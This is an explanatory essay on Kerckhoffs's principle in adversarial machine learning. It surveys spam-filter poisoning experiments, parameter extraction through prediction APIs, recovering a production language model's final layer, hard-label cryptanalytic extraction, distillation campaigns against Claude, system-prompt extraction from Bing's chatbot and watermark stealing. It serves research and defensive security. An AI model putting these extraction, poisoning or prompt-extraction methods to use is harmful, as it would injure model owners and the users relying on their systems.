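# Kerckhoffs's Principle in Machine Learning: What an Attacker Should Be Assumed to Know

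## What does Kerckhoffs's principle ask of a learned system?

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing secure systems that comes from cryptography and is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs. The designer assumes that the enemy knows how the system works, and makes its security depend on one small secret, the key, which the owners can change. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems that somebody is trying to deceive, corrupt or copy, use the principle to help decide how much knowledge to assume an attacker has when they test a spam filter or an intrusion detector. But a learned system has no key, so the principle can't be applied to it unchanged.

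### The rule in cryptography

Writing about the French army in *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883), Kerckhoffs distinguished ciphers that a few people might use for a short exchange of letters from a cipher that army commanders would use among themselves for an unlimited time. He listed six requirements for the army's cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

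Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system (tables, codebooks, mechanical devices), not the key. Even without traitors, an army that gives the same codebook to many officers risks losing it whenever any of them fights, and he would have condemned the codebook then in use for that reason alone. He also thought openness would help, because military schools could teach an open method, and officers who had studied codebreaking would stop making the mistakes that reveal the keys of good ciphers. He called the ability to change keys essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in a long campaign.

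Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gives the rule in its shortest form: "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas's encyclopedia entry, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, defines it more fully. Security must lie only in the choice of keys, and the designer should assume that everything else, including the algorithm, is public knowledge. This assumption does not require the designer to publish the design, which matters for companies that run a secret model.

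In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* extended the idea from ciphers to computers in general and called it open design. They wrote that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on attackers' ignorance (reprinted in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*). Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it before relying on it. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. A footnote records a dissent, mostly from people used to military security. The dissenters accepted that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but some of them would have kept the design secret anyway, arguing that secrecy makes breaking in harder and especially raises the risk of getting caught. So even in 1975 the dispute was over whether secrecy is a useful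 addition, and hardly anyone argued that protection should depend on it.

### Why a cipher has a key and a trained model does not

Cryptographers designed ciphers to have two separate parts, a method and a key. The method is public, takes years to design and check, and stays in use for a long time. The key is short, random, and unrelated to anything an attacker could study. If it leaks, the owners can replace it without changing the method. With a sound modern cipher, someone with an almost correct key can't read any of the message.

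A learned system has more parts than a cipher, and it isn't designed around a secret. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses the spam filter SpamBayes as one of its two main cases. SpamBayes is simple enough to show all the parts in order.

The system learns from data, here emails that people have marked as spam or as legitimate mail ("ham"). Its features are the properties of an email that it considers. SpamBayes uses tokens, which are roughly words, and records whether each one occurs in the message. The training algorithm turns the marked emails into a rule. In SpamBayes, it uses how often each token occurs in spam and in ham to give the token a spam score, a smoothed estimate of the probability that an email containing it is spam. These scores are the filter's parameters, the numbers that training produces, of which a large neural network has billions.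 To classify a new message, the filter treats its tokens as independent evidence, combines their scores into one score for the message, and compares that score with two decision thresholds. The output is a label: spam, ham or unsure. Some systems also reveal the score. An output that gives only the decision is called a hard label.

Training is a function in the mathematical sense. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of Huang and colleagues,

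f = H(D),

where D is the training data expressed in the chosen features, H is the training algorithm and f is the classifier that comes out. Unless training involves random choices, an attacker who knows H, the features and D can run the training again and obtain exactly the same f. An attacker who already holds f can study it directly, without knowing D at all.

The parameters look like the natural candidate for a key. They are a poor one:

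- They come from the data, so anyone with similar data can get similar ones. A spammer can collect ordinary email too.
- Replacing them is expensive, and may not help. Retraining on the same mail gives back much the same token scores.
- The system gives them away as it works, since every label carries a little information about where the classifier draws its line.
- The attacker does not need them exactly. Huang and colleagues describe search methods that find an input which slips past a classifier at close to the lowest cost to the attacker, without first reconstructing the classifier's boundary. The methods cover a broad family of classifiers (those that split the space of inputs into two sets, one of them convex), and for some measures of cost the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

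"Polynomially many" can still be far too many. According to the same paper, a filter may use hundreds of thousands of words as features, and a real spammer cannot query it with a list of feature values. He has to compose an email that produces them.

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applied each of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to machine learning and judged that keeping a design secret helps the defender rather little. An attacker who can see a model's predictions can use them to train a substitute, called a surrogate model, then look for inputs that mislead the surrogate and use them against the original. Such attacks tend to transfer, meaning they also work on the original, because different models often share many of their errors. Papernot also notes that machine learning does follow the cryptographers in privacy, where designers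 mostly aim for guarantees that hold whatever the attacker knows. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much any one person's record can affect what the system releases.

### What attackers want, know and can do

The literature on learned systems deals mainly with four kinds of attack:

- In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the finished model misjudges it, as when a spammer pads an advertisement with innocent words.
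- In poisoning, the attacker plants or changes training data so that the system learns a worse rule.
- In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to a model, records the outputs and builds a copy from them.
- In a privacy attack, the attacker uses the model or its outputs to find out something about the training data or the people in it.

For each of these, researchers use a threat model to describe what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They usually grade the attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or grey-box, and Vassilev also lists these grades in slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker knows something in between. A spammer who knows which features a filter uses but has never seen its training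 mail is a grey-box attacker, and so is a spammer who has read half of the mail but does not know which algorithm the filter runs. The two would attack differently, and a defence that stops one might not stop the other. It is therefore more informative to list the secrecy assumptions separately, each naming a particular part of the system that the attacker is assumed not to know.

An attacker's knowledge is also separate from his capability, which is what he can do to the system. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists the two as distinct items next to the attacker's goals, and Huang and colleagues treat them under separate headings. For example, a spammer controls every word of his message, but even if he has read the filter's source code, he does not fully control the message's route or arrival time and has no control over the information that mail relays add on the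 way.

Attackers also differ in how they can change the data. Huang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can insert a small number of data points and choose their contents freely from one who can alter any or all of the existing points, but only by a limited amount. The spammer is the first kind. Someone who adds spurious traffic to a network to mislead an anomaly detector is closer to the second, since other people's traffic passes over the same links and he cannot remove it.

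Researchers designing a poisoning attack on SpamBayes ruled out attacks that need spam to be labelled as legitimate, because a spammer would have little ability to cause such errors. The filter's usual customers are individuals and small organisations, who have no reason to sabotage their own filter, and it is hard to trick a person into marking obvious spam as legitimate. It is easier to trick someone into marking a scrambled but otherwise legitimate message as spam, so the attack relied on that error instead. A spammer with the same knowledge could do more against web mail, where, the researchers add, many of the users may themselves be malicious and may mislabel messages on purpose.

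An attacker can therefore know a great deal about a system without having much power over it, and the reverse also happens. A spammer who knows only his victim's language can send emails containing every word in that language's dictionary. If the filter trains on these emails as spam, the spam scores of ordinary words rise and it begins to block legitimate mail, perhaps until the victim turns it off.

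Kerckhoffs's principle concerns only what the attacker knows. A tester who follows it tells the attacker how the system works, but need not let him send a million queries or rewrite half of the training set. In practice, though, some abilities produce knowledge. A spammer who mails a particular filter knows part of the data it will process because he wrote it. The term "black-box" describes what an attacker knows in terms of something he can do, which is query the model. How much he learns that way depends on his query budget, the number of inputs he can submit before somebody stops him or his money runs out.

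### Two ways to get the attacker wrong

Huang and colleagues state the principle as "the security of a system should not rely on unrealistic expectations of secrecy." If a system depends heavily on secrets, exposing them immediately compromises it, so a designer should make minimal assumptions about what can realistically be kept secret. But a model of the attacker can also be too pessimistic if it gives him an unrealistic amount of information. They give the example of an "omnipotent" adversary who has complete knowledge of the algorithm, the feature space and the data, and can therefore construct the learned classifier exactly and design the best possible attack on it. "Omniscient" would be more accurate, since the passage describes what this attacker knows and gives him no extra powers. They conclude that designers must consider carefully what a realistic adversary can know and quantify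 the effects of that information.

This rule is looser than the one in the encyclopedia. Under Petitcolas's definition, the key is secret and the rest is public, so the designer has no discretion. Under this rule, the designer has to judge what is "unrealistic" and could err in either direction.

Suppose a company blocks any message with a spam score above 0.9, and its protection depends on outsiders not knowing the token scores. (The numbers here are invented.) A spammer whose advertisement scores 0.95 has to experiment by sending variants to an account of his own and seeing which ones arrive. If a former employee then sells him a copy of the filter, he can calculate which dozen harmless words lower the score to 0.85, and his message reaches every mailbox in the company on the first attempt. The company has no key to change. It can lower the threshold to 0.8, but then it blocks more legitimate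 mail, and the spammer can respond by adding a few more words.

A second company makes the opposite mistake. Its engineers assume that the spammer has read every email in the training set and can calculate every score. A filter that relies on words looks worthless against such an attacker, so they remove it and keep only a list of known bad senders. Ordinary spammers, who had never seen the token scores and would mostly have failed against the old filter, now get through from any new address. The company lets in more spam every day to guard against an attacker who could already read all of its mail and would probably use that access for something more profitable than advertising.

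Neither company asked how much harder the secret made an attack. If knowing the token scores saves a spammer twenty test messages, hiding them is a small inconvenience to him, and the first company should not have relied on it. If he would otherwise need several million, secrecy gives real protection until the scores leak. The attacker's information therefore has to be quantified by how much effort it saves him. The omniscient attacker is still useful as a limiting case. In their network study, Huang and colleagues included an attacker who knows all future traffic on every link, which they acknowledged to be impossible, to see how far that kind of poisoning could go.

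Their own assumptions fall between the two companies'. They generally suppose that the attacker knows the training algorithm and, in many cases, has partial or complete information about the training set, such as its distribution. They accept secrecy more readily for the data than for the algorithm, because organisations often protect user data for other reasons. They list three things an attacker might know: the algorithm, the feature space and the data. They don't list the parameters separately, which makes sense if the attacker must reconstruct the classifier from these ingredients. But a finished model is also a file, which can leak on its own. Papernot notes that a black-box model can later become a white-box one through a leak by an insider or reverse engineering of a device that runs the model. In either case, the attacker gets the classifier without having seen any of the training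 data.

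## Which parts of a learned system can be kept secret?

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, proposed two tests for whether a secret in a learned system can do the job of a cipher's key. Their guide is for researchers who test defences against inputs that someone has altered to mislead a model. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, it lets the defender keep only a small amount of information secret, and only if he can justify it. The secret should generally pass both tests:

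- It is easy to replace. If it leaks, the defender has an efficient way to generate a new one.
- Queries do not reveal it. An attacker who can send inputs and see outputs cannot extract any information about it.

The guide illustrates them with two ways of adding random numbers to a model. Suppose a classifier gives an image scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.5 for fox, and the defender adds the same secret vector, (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), to every output. (The numbers are invented.) The attacker sees (2.3, 0.6, 0.6). If he knows the rest of the model, he can calculate what the output should have been and subtract:

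(2.3, 0.6, 0.6) − (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) = (0.3, −0.4, 0.1).

The attacker learns the whole secret from one query and can then remove it from every later output. This secret passes the first test because the defender can quickly pick another vector, but the new vector stays secret only until the attacker's next query.

Now suppose the defender draws a new vector for each prediction. The same image might give (2.3, 0.6, 0.6) the first time and (1.8, 1.1, 1.0) the second. Subtraction gives the attacker a vector the defender has already discarded, which doesn't help him predict the next one. Carlini and colleagues accept this secrecy as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers. But keeping the numbers secret may not protect the model, because the attacker can average the noise away if its mean is zero. After sending the same image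 10,000 times, he has the clean scores with an error about a hundredth as large as the noise in a single answer.

Taken literally, the second test is very strict, because even a failed password guess rules out one password. The practical question is how much of the secret an attacker can learn within their query budget.

### The algorithm, the features and the training data

The 2019 guide says it is unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm can be kept secret, even from a black-box attacker. One reason is that there are few good algorithms to choose from. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied cloud services that train a model on a customer's data and then answer queries sent by programs through an API (application programming interface). Google did not say which training algorithm its service used, and Amazon documented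 its service only in part, but the researchers still worked out Amazon's model type. They also note that the settings of a training algorithm often come from a few standard values, which an attacker can try. An owner whose algorithm becomes known can switch to another, but has to retrain and retest the system, and the attacker can guess again.

Features are harder to guess, although many services publish them. The services in the 2016 study gave users a list of input features and their types, and BigML also gave the range, mean and standard deviation of each. Some interfaces accept raw input, such as text, and convert it into features internally, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker can use the interface to learn this conversion too. According to the 2019 guide, however, features can be difficult to reverse-engineer in malware detection and language modelling. Replacing features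 means measuring the whole training set again, and may make the model worse because the owner presumably chose the most useful ones first.

Training data leaks through the model trained on it. The attacks on Amazon's service indirectly revealed summary statistics about the private training set. Extracting a kernel logistic regression model revealed a good deal about individual training examples, because this type of model stores some of them in its parameters. Language models can also memorise text, and researchers have got them to reproduce training passages word for word, including people's names and contact details. Personal data fails the first test completely, because a hospital can't change a patient's medical history by collecting new records.

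### Extracting parameters from confidence values

Tramèr and colleagues started the modern work on model extraction by showing how little an attacker needs when the interface returns precise confidence values. Their simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Here x is the input, w is the list of weights and β is the constant. An attacker can undo the last step by calculating log(confidence / (1 − confidence)), which equals w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are usually enough to find them.

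In an invented example with two features, an attacker can recover the complete model with three queries. The input (0, 0) returns a confidence of 0.6225, which gives a bias of β = 0.5. The input (1, 0) returns 0.9241, so w₁ + β = 2.5 and the first weight is 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.3775, so w₂ + β = −0.5 and the second weight is −1.

The real attacks were not much harder. The researchers trained models in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's, then extracted copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tested. On Amazon, extracting a model of handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and a model trained on census data took 1,485 queries. On BigML, two decision trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. The attack on the trees used confidence values to recognise which path an input had taken, because a decision tree gives no equations to solve. BigML charged roughly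 $0.10 to $5 per thousand queries, so the larger attack there would have cost about $20 at most.

Returning only hard labels, without confidence scores, makes a model harder to extract but doesn't prevent it. Using only hard labels, Tramèr and colleagues extracted several types of model, and their copies matched the targets on more than 99% of possible inputs. They needed up to 100 times as many queries as with confidence scores, which is still practical for models this small.

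### The architecture and last layer of a language model

Commercial language models are far larger, and their owners often keep even the architecture (the arrangement and sizes of the layers) secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one of these sizes, and in some cases a whole layer, from models that OpenAI was selling at the time.

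A language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word) by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The last layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width between 4,096 and 8,192. LLaMA's last layer is a table of weights W with 32,000 rows and h columns, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns.

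This reveals the width h. If h were 2, the scores for any third prompt would be a linear combination of the scores for the first two. An attacker can collect scores for more and more prompts and count how many sets of scores are linearly independent. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model used to check the method, the count rose with each prompt until it stopped at about 2,048, the correct width. The same scores also determine W, except for an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

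The researchers knew of no commercial interface that returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens, but let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. The researchers could use the bias to bring any token into the top five, and so reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they found the widths of two small models, ada (1,024) for $1 and babbage (2,048) for $2. Recovering the whole last layer cost $4 and took fewer than 20 million queries for ada, and cost $12 and took fewer than 40 million for babbage. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They did not extract the last layer of either version, but estimated that it would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

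OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. They could do this quickly, whereas changing the width would have required training a new model. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have been enough, because other versions of the attack needed only the bias and the chosen token. The attack is about ten times cheaper when the interface offers both the bias and the log-probabilities. The researchers also suggest that the owner could add dummy columns and random noise to the last layer, so that a model of width 768 appears to have a width of 1,024.

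Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. Earlier methods for extracting entire networks don't carry over to production language models, which take tokens instead of continuous numbers, contain components those methods can't handle, and are orders of magnitude larger. An attacker can also learn about a network's architecture by means other than its interface. The same paper cites earlier work in which an attacker running a program on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

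### When the interface returns only labels

Several groups of cryptographers have studied extraction as if a network's parameters were a secret key. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) counts 64 × (m − n) secret bits in a network with m parameters and n neurons, since the attacker does not need to know the scale of each neuron. For a network with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons, that is about 60 million bits, whereas a typical modern cipher key has 128 or 256. This size overstates the difficulty of extraction, because an attacker can recover the parameters a few at a time, unlike the bits of a sound cipher's key.

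The early attacks of this kind needed the network's raw numerical output, and their inventors described returning only hard labels as a defence against exact extraction. Chen and colleagues showed that this defence was incomplete, but their method took exponential time, and they demonstrated it only on networks with at most four neurons in the hidden layers.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster method. It works on networks in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. While no neuron switches between the two, the network behaves like a linear function, and the boundary between "dog" and "cat" is flat. Where the boundary bends, a neuron has switched. Using labels alone, the attacker finds a point on the boundary,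 follows the boundary to a bend, and repeats this until there are enough bends to work out each neuron's weights, layer by layer. The last step is to decide which side of each switching point is "on". The researchers reported extracting the network with 935,370 parameters, which they had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They estimated that the earlier method would need 2^256 steps on the same network.

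That result is weaker than it sounds. Ito, Miura and Todo point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that the experiments on trained networks used a white-box implementation for the last step. It used the true weights to calculate the direction of the boundary and the network's internal state to detect each switch, and an attacker who sees only labels has access to neither. Carlini and colleagues later added a black-box demonstration, but on a small artificial network whose untrained weights had a structure that made the last step much easier.

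The theory also had a problem. In an earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same three researchers showed that a single neuron that is almost always on can stop the attack. The attacker has to see the neuron switch, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They proposed recovering such neurons from their effect on later layers instead.

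A 2026 paper claims the first complete black-box extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. Its method finds the side of each neuron's boundary on which the neuron is active by comparing directions the attacker has already collected, so this step needs no further queries. In a test on a larger network, with accurate values for everything recovered before this step, the method identified the active side correctly for 506 of 510 neurons, while the older method did so for 337 from the same data.

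The networks in the complete attack classified pictures of digits or clothing and had only 16 neurons in each of four or six hidden layers. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 inputs, which were random noise rather than real pictures. The attacks took about 5 billion queries for four layers and 106 billion for six, or roughly 400,000 and 7.5 million queries for each of the network's approximately 14,000 parameters. Extracting a logistic regression model with confidence values takes about one query per parameter. At the minimum price that Google set in 2016, $0.50 per thousand queries, the attacks would cost about $2.7 million and $53 million, while anyone could train an equivalent network from the public data for almost nothing.

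The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input, and receives answers from a network that calculates with high precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the assumption about architecture. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up a slow computing step by several orders of magnitude and extends the approach to LeNet-5, a small image network of a more practical type. Hard labels still make exact extraction of a commercial-size network impractical. A designer can reasonably rely on that today, but should expect extraction to become easier.

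### Copying a model without its parameters

A competitor may not care about the parameters. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims of model stealing. Fidelity means that the copy gives the same output as the original on every input, while accuracy only requires it to perform as well on some task. Accuracy is much easier to achieve, usually through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

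In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its language model, Claude, without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

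Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave much larger numbers. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges, made through more than 3,500 accounts between May and July. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* adds 23 million exchanges by Moonshot in the same months.

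Anthropic made these attributions itself, based on evidence such as network addresses, request metadata and tips from other companies. It competes with the firms it accuses and campaigns for export controls against China, and its February post uses the accusations to argue for those controls. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment and that China has rejected the claims. The NSA, CISA and FBI support the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory that names six firms. But some of the advisory's details look wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year. It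 also infers from the scale of the copying that distillation is the core of these firms' development, which doesn't follow, because the number of exchanges shows how much the firms collected but is weak evidence of how much their models improved.

Even so, the figures give some idea of a determined attacker's query budget. In the February case, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a per-account limit would have had to be very low to stop the copying. Anthropic says that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query may look plausible alone, and that the suspicious pattern appears only over many requests. The agencies advise companies to look for such patterns, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to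 suspected copiers. None of these measures stops a firm from buying logs of legitimate customers' conversations with the model, which Tom's Hardware says is also happening.

As far as these accounts show, Claude's parameters stayed secret throughout. The copiers could get what they wanted from Claude's answers, which Anthropic can't keep secret from its customers.

### Leaks outside the interface

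Papernot's warnings about leaks and reverse-engineered devices have both come true for well-known systems.

Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about two weeks, copies were circulating publicly, and Meta had no way to recall them. Replacing the model would not have helped, because the old one still worked for anyone who had a copy. Saltzer and Schroeder had pointed out in 1975 that it is unrealistic to try to keep a widely distributed system secret.

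NeuralHash was a neural network that reduced a photograph to a short code. In 2021 Apple planned to use it to find known images of child abuse on its customers' phones. Apple did not intend to release the network, but it was already in the phones' operating system, and a developer extracted it that August. Other people soon produced pairs of unrelated images with the same code. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final, and that a second, private check on its servers would catch false matches.

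Cylance sold antivirus software that used machine learning and ran on customers' computers. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company, reverse-engineered the product and found that it was biased in favour of a particular video game. They used this bias to make the software classify most of the malicious programs they tried as safe. The secret was a single fact about the model, and the researchers could exploit it without a copy of all the model's parameters.

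In the same year, Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that Proofpoint, which filters email for companies, was including its filter's scores in message headers. They collected the scores, trained their own copy of the filter, and used it to learn what made a message score well. This was extraction through an interface, though Proofpoint had probably not thought of the headers as one.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers avoids the risks of distributing it but still has to prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, describes dozens of ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the supply chain. It also defines five levels of security according to the attacker that each should stop. The lowest is for amateurs, and the highest is for the best-funded operations of the most capable states, which RAND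 thought companies could not yet withstand. Assuming that the weights will stay secret may therefore be reasonable when the attacker is a spammer, but not when it is an intelligence service.

### Thresholds, prompts, watermark keys and random numbers

The remaining candidates are small, so they all do well on the first test. Most of them do badly on the second.

Because a decision threshold is a single number, an attacker who can gradually adjust an input's score and see each decision can halve the range of possible values with each query. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. Papernot considers a system that refuses to answer when its confidence is below some threshold, and expects attackers to adapt to it, though with more effort. Knowing a threshold can also reveal another secret. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of biased queries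 per prompt according to the model's width, and noted that anyone who discovered the limit could calculate the width.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company puts before each conversation with a language model. In February 2023, a student, Kevin Liu, extracted the instructions for Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, including its internal name, Sydney, and Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine. A company can rewrite a prompt in minutes, but users can try to extract the new one too, because the model still receives it as input. A prompt is therefore a bad place for a password or anything else that would do harm if it became public.

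A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, determined by a secret key, that lets the owner recognise the model's output. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that an attacker can learn enough about the pattern from a model's answers to forge or remove it, without recovering the key. The owner can generate a new key at once, but text already in circulation carries the old pattern. To recognise that text, the owner must keep checking for the old pattern and may therefore accept forgeries.

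Papernot discusses another kind of watermark, which marks the model instead of its output. The owner trains the model to react to a secret trigger, then can recognise a stolen copy by querying it. The owner must commit to the trigger before the thief acts, and Papernot thinks this favours the thief, because it is currently easier to remove such a reaction than to insert one that lasts.

Of these candidates, only fresh random numbers pass both tests, and only if the attacker can't predict them. If the defender starts the random number generator from the same value each time, it produces the same numbers each time, which is equivalent to using the fixed vector.

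### The candidates compared

| Part | How it gets out | What replacing it takes | Easy to replace? | Safe from queries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Guessing among common methods; queries, as Tramèr and colleagues showed on Amazon | New method, retraining and testing | No | No |
| Features | Documentation; queries | New measurements and retraining | No | Sometimes, if the conversion from raw input is complex |
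| Training data | Memorised examples; summary statistics in the model | New data, but leaked personal data stays leaked | No | Only in part |
| Architecture | Queries that reveal the width; programs on the same server | A new model | No | Only in part |
| Parameters | Queries, for small models; insiders; reverse engineering of devices; theft | Retraining, which may give similar parameters | No | For large models with restricted outputs, mostly yes at present |
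| Threshold | A few queries near the boundary | Changing one number, at some cost in errors | Yes | No |
| System prompt | The model's answers | Rewriting some text | Yes | No |
| Watermark key | Patterns in the output | A new key, but old text keeps the old pattern | Partly | The key perhaps, the pattern no |
| Fresh random numbers | A predictable generator | Nothing, since each is used once | Yes | Yes |

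## How much does an attacker gain from knowing more?

Whether a secret is worth keeping depends on how well an attacker can do without it. Researchers can measure this by comparing attackers with the same goal and the same power over the system but different knowledge of it. Two early studies by overlapping groups at Berkeley made this comparison for poisoning attacks, one on the spam filter SpamBayes and the other on a detector of unusual network traffic.

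### Knowing which words the victim will receive

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested the dictionary attack in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). In this attack, a spammer fills emails with ordinary words so that SpamBayes learns to block legitimate mail. The attack works best when the emails include every word that will appear in the legitimate mail, so the spammer benefits from knowing which words those are.

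The formula for a word's spam score shows why. Before smoothing, it is

score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)).

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. In an invented example, there are 2,500 emails of each kind, and "subcontractor" occurs in 10 legitimate emails and no spam, so its score is 0. If the spammer sends 300 emails containing the word, its score rises to 0.96. If those emails also contain a common word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate emails and 1,500 spam emails, that word's score rises only from 0.43 to 0.45.

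Rare words are therefore the ones worth poisoning. A given rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, but as Huang and colleagues point out, most messages contain several rare words. Because SpamBayes scores each word separately, the spammer gains a little from every correct guess, while a wrong guess only makes his email longer.

The researchers tried several word lists on a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Each attack added 101 emails, about 1% of the set. The table's figures come from a later, fuller account of the experiment. The original paper gives 36% for the longer Usenet list. Usenet was a collection of public discussion groups. "Misclassified" includes messages that the filter marked as unsure.

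| Words in each attack email | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| An English dictionary (98,568 words) | 18% |
| The 25,000 most common words on Usenet | 19% |
| The 90,000 most common words on Usenet | 37% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |

A spammer who uses a dictionary knows only the victim's language, while Usenet also supplies slang and common misspellings. The Usenet attack does just as much damage with a quarter as many words, so its emails are shorter. With the number of attack emails doubled to 204, the dictionary version contained seven times as many tokens as the original training set, and the Usenet version 1.8 times as many.

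The biggest improvement is the last one, from 37% to 96%. Nobody can send every possible word, but a spammer who knew his victim's vocabulary could come close to the same result with a much shorter list, because words the victim never receives have no effect. The public lists presumably lack things like surnames, product names and office jargon.

### Knowing one particular message

In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block one particular email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a company that doesn't want a customer to see a competitor's bid. The company may know the competitor's name, products and staff, and perhaps the template such bids follow.

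The experiment used 20 legitimate emails as targets and gave the attacker a 10%, 30%, 50% or 90% chance of guessing each word correctly. The attacker then sent 300 emails containing the guessed words to a filter with 5,000 training messages. At 30%, the attack changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. The paper shows the other three results only as bars in a chart, but the same group later repeated the experiment and published the numbers. In the repeat, the attacker knew a fixed share of the words in each target, every target had more than 100 tokens, and the attack emails made up only 1% of the training set.

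| Share of the target's words known | Still delivered as legitimate | Marked unsure | Marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

How much the attacker gains from knowing all of the words instead of half depends on his goal. If he only needs the filter to stop treating the bid as normal mail, his success rate rises from 94% to 100%. If he needs the bid to go into the spam folder, where the customer is unlikely to look, it rises from 23% to 86%.

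These percentages also depend a lot on the experimental setup. In the original version, an attacker who had a 50% chance of guessing each word and sent 100 emails to a filter with 5,000 training messages succeeded 32% of the time. In a later version, an attacker who knew half of the words succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though his emails made up half as large a share of the training set. I trust the direction of the results more than any single number.

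Detailed knowledge also makes the attack harder to detect. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new email, and discards the email if it causes too many extra mistakes. In their first tests, the defence caught every dictionary email without discarding any ordinary spam, but it could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. In the later tests, it caught only a quarter of the emails sent by an attacker who knew every word of the target. The defence stops a spammer who knows only the language, so knowledge of the victim's mail becomes much more valuable.

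### Watching one link or the whole network

The second study concerned Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector measures the traffic on every link in five-minute intervals and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation. It treats traffic that fits these patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of a measurement doesn't fit them.

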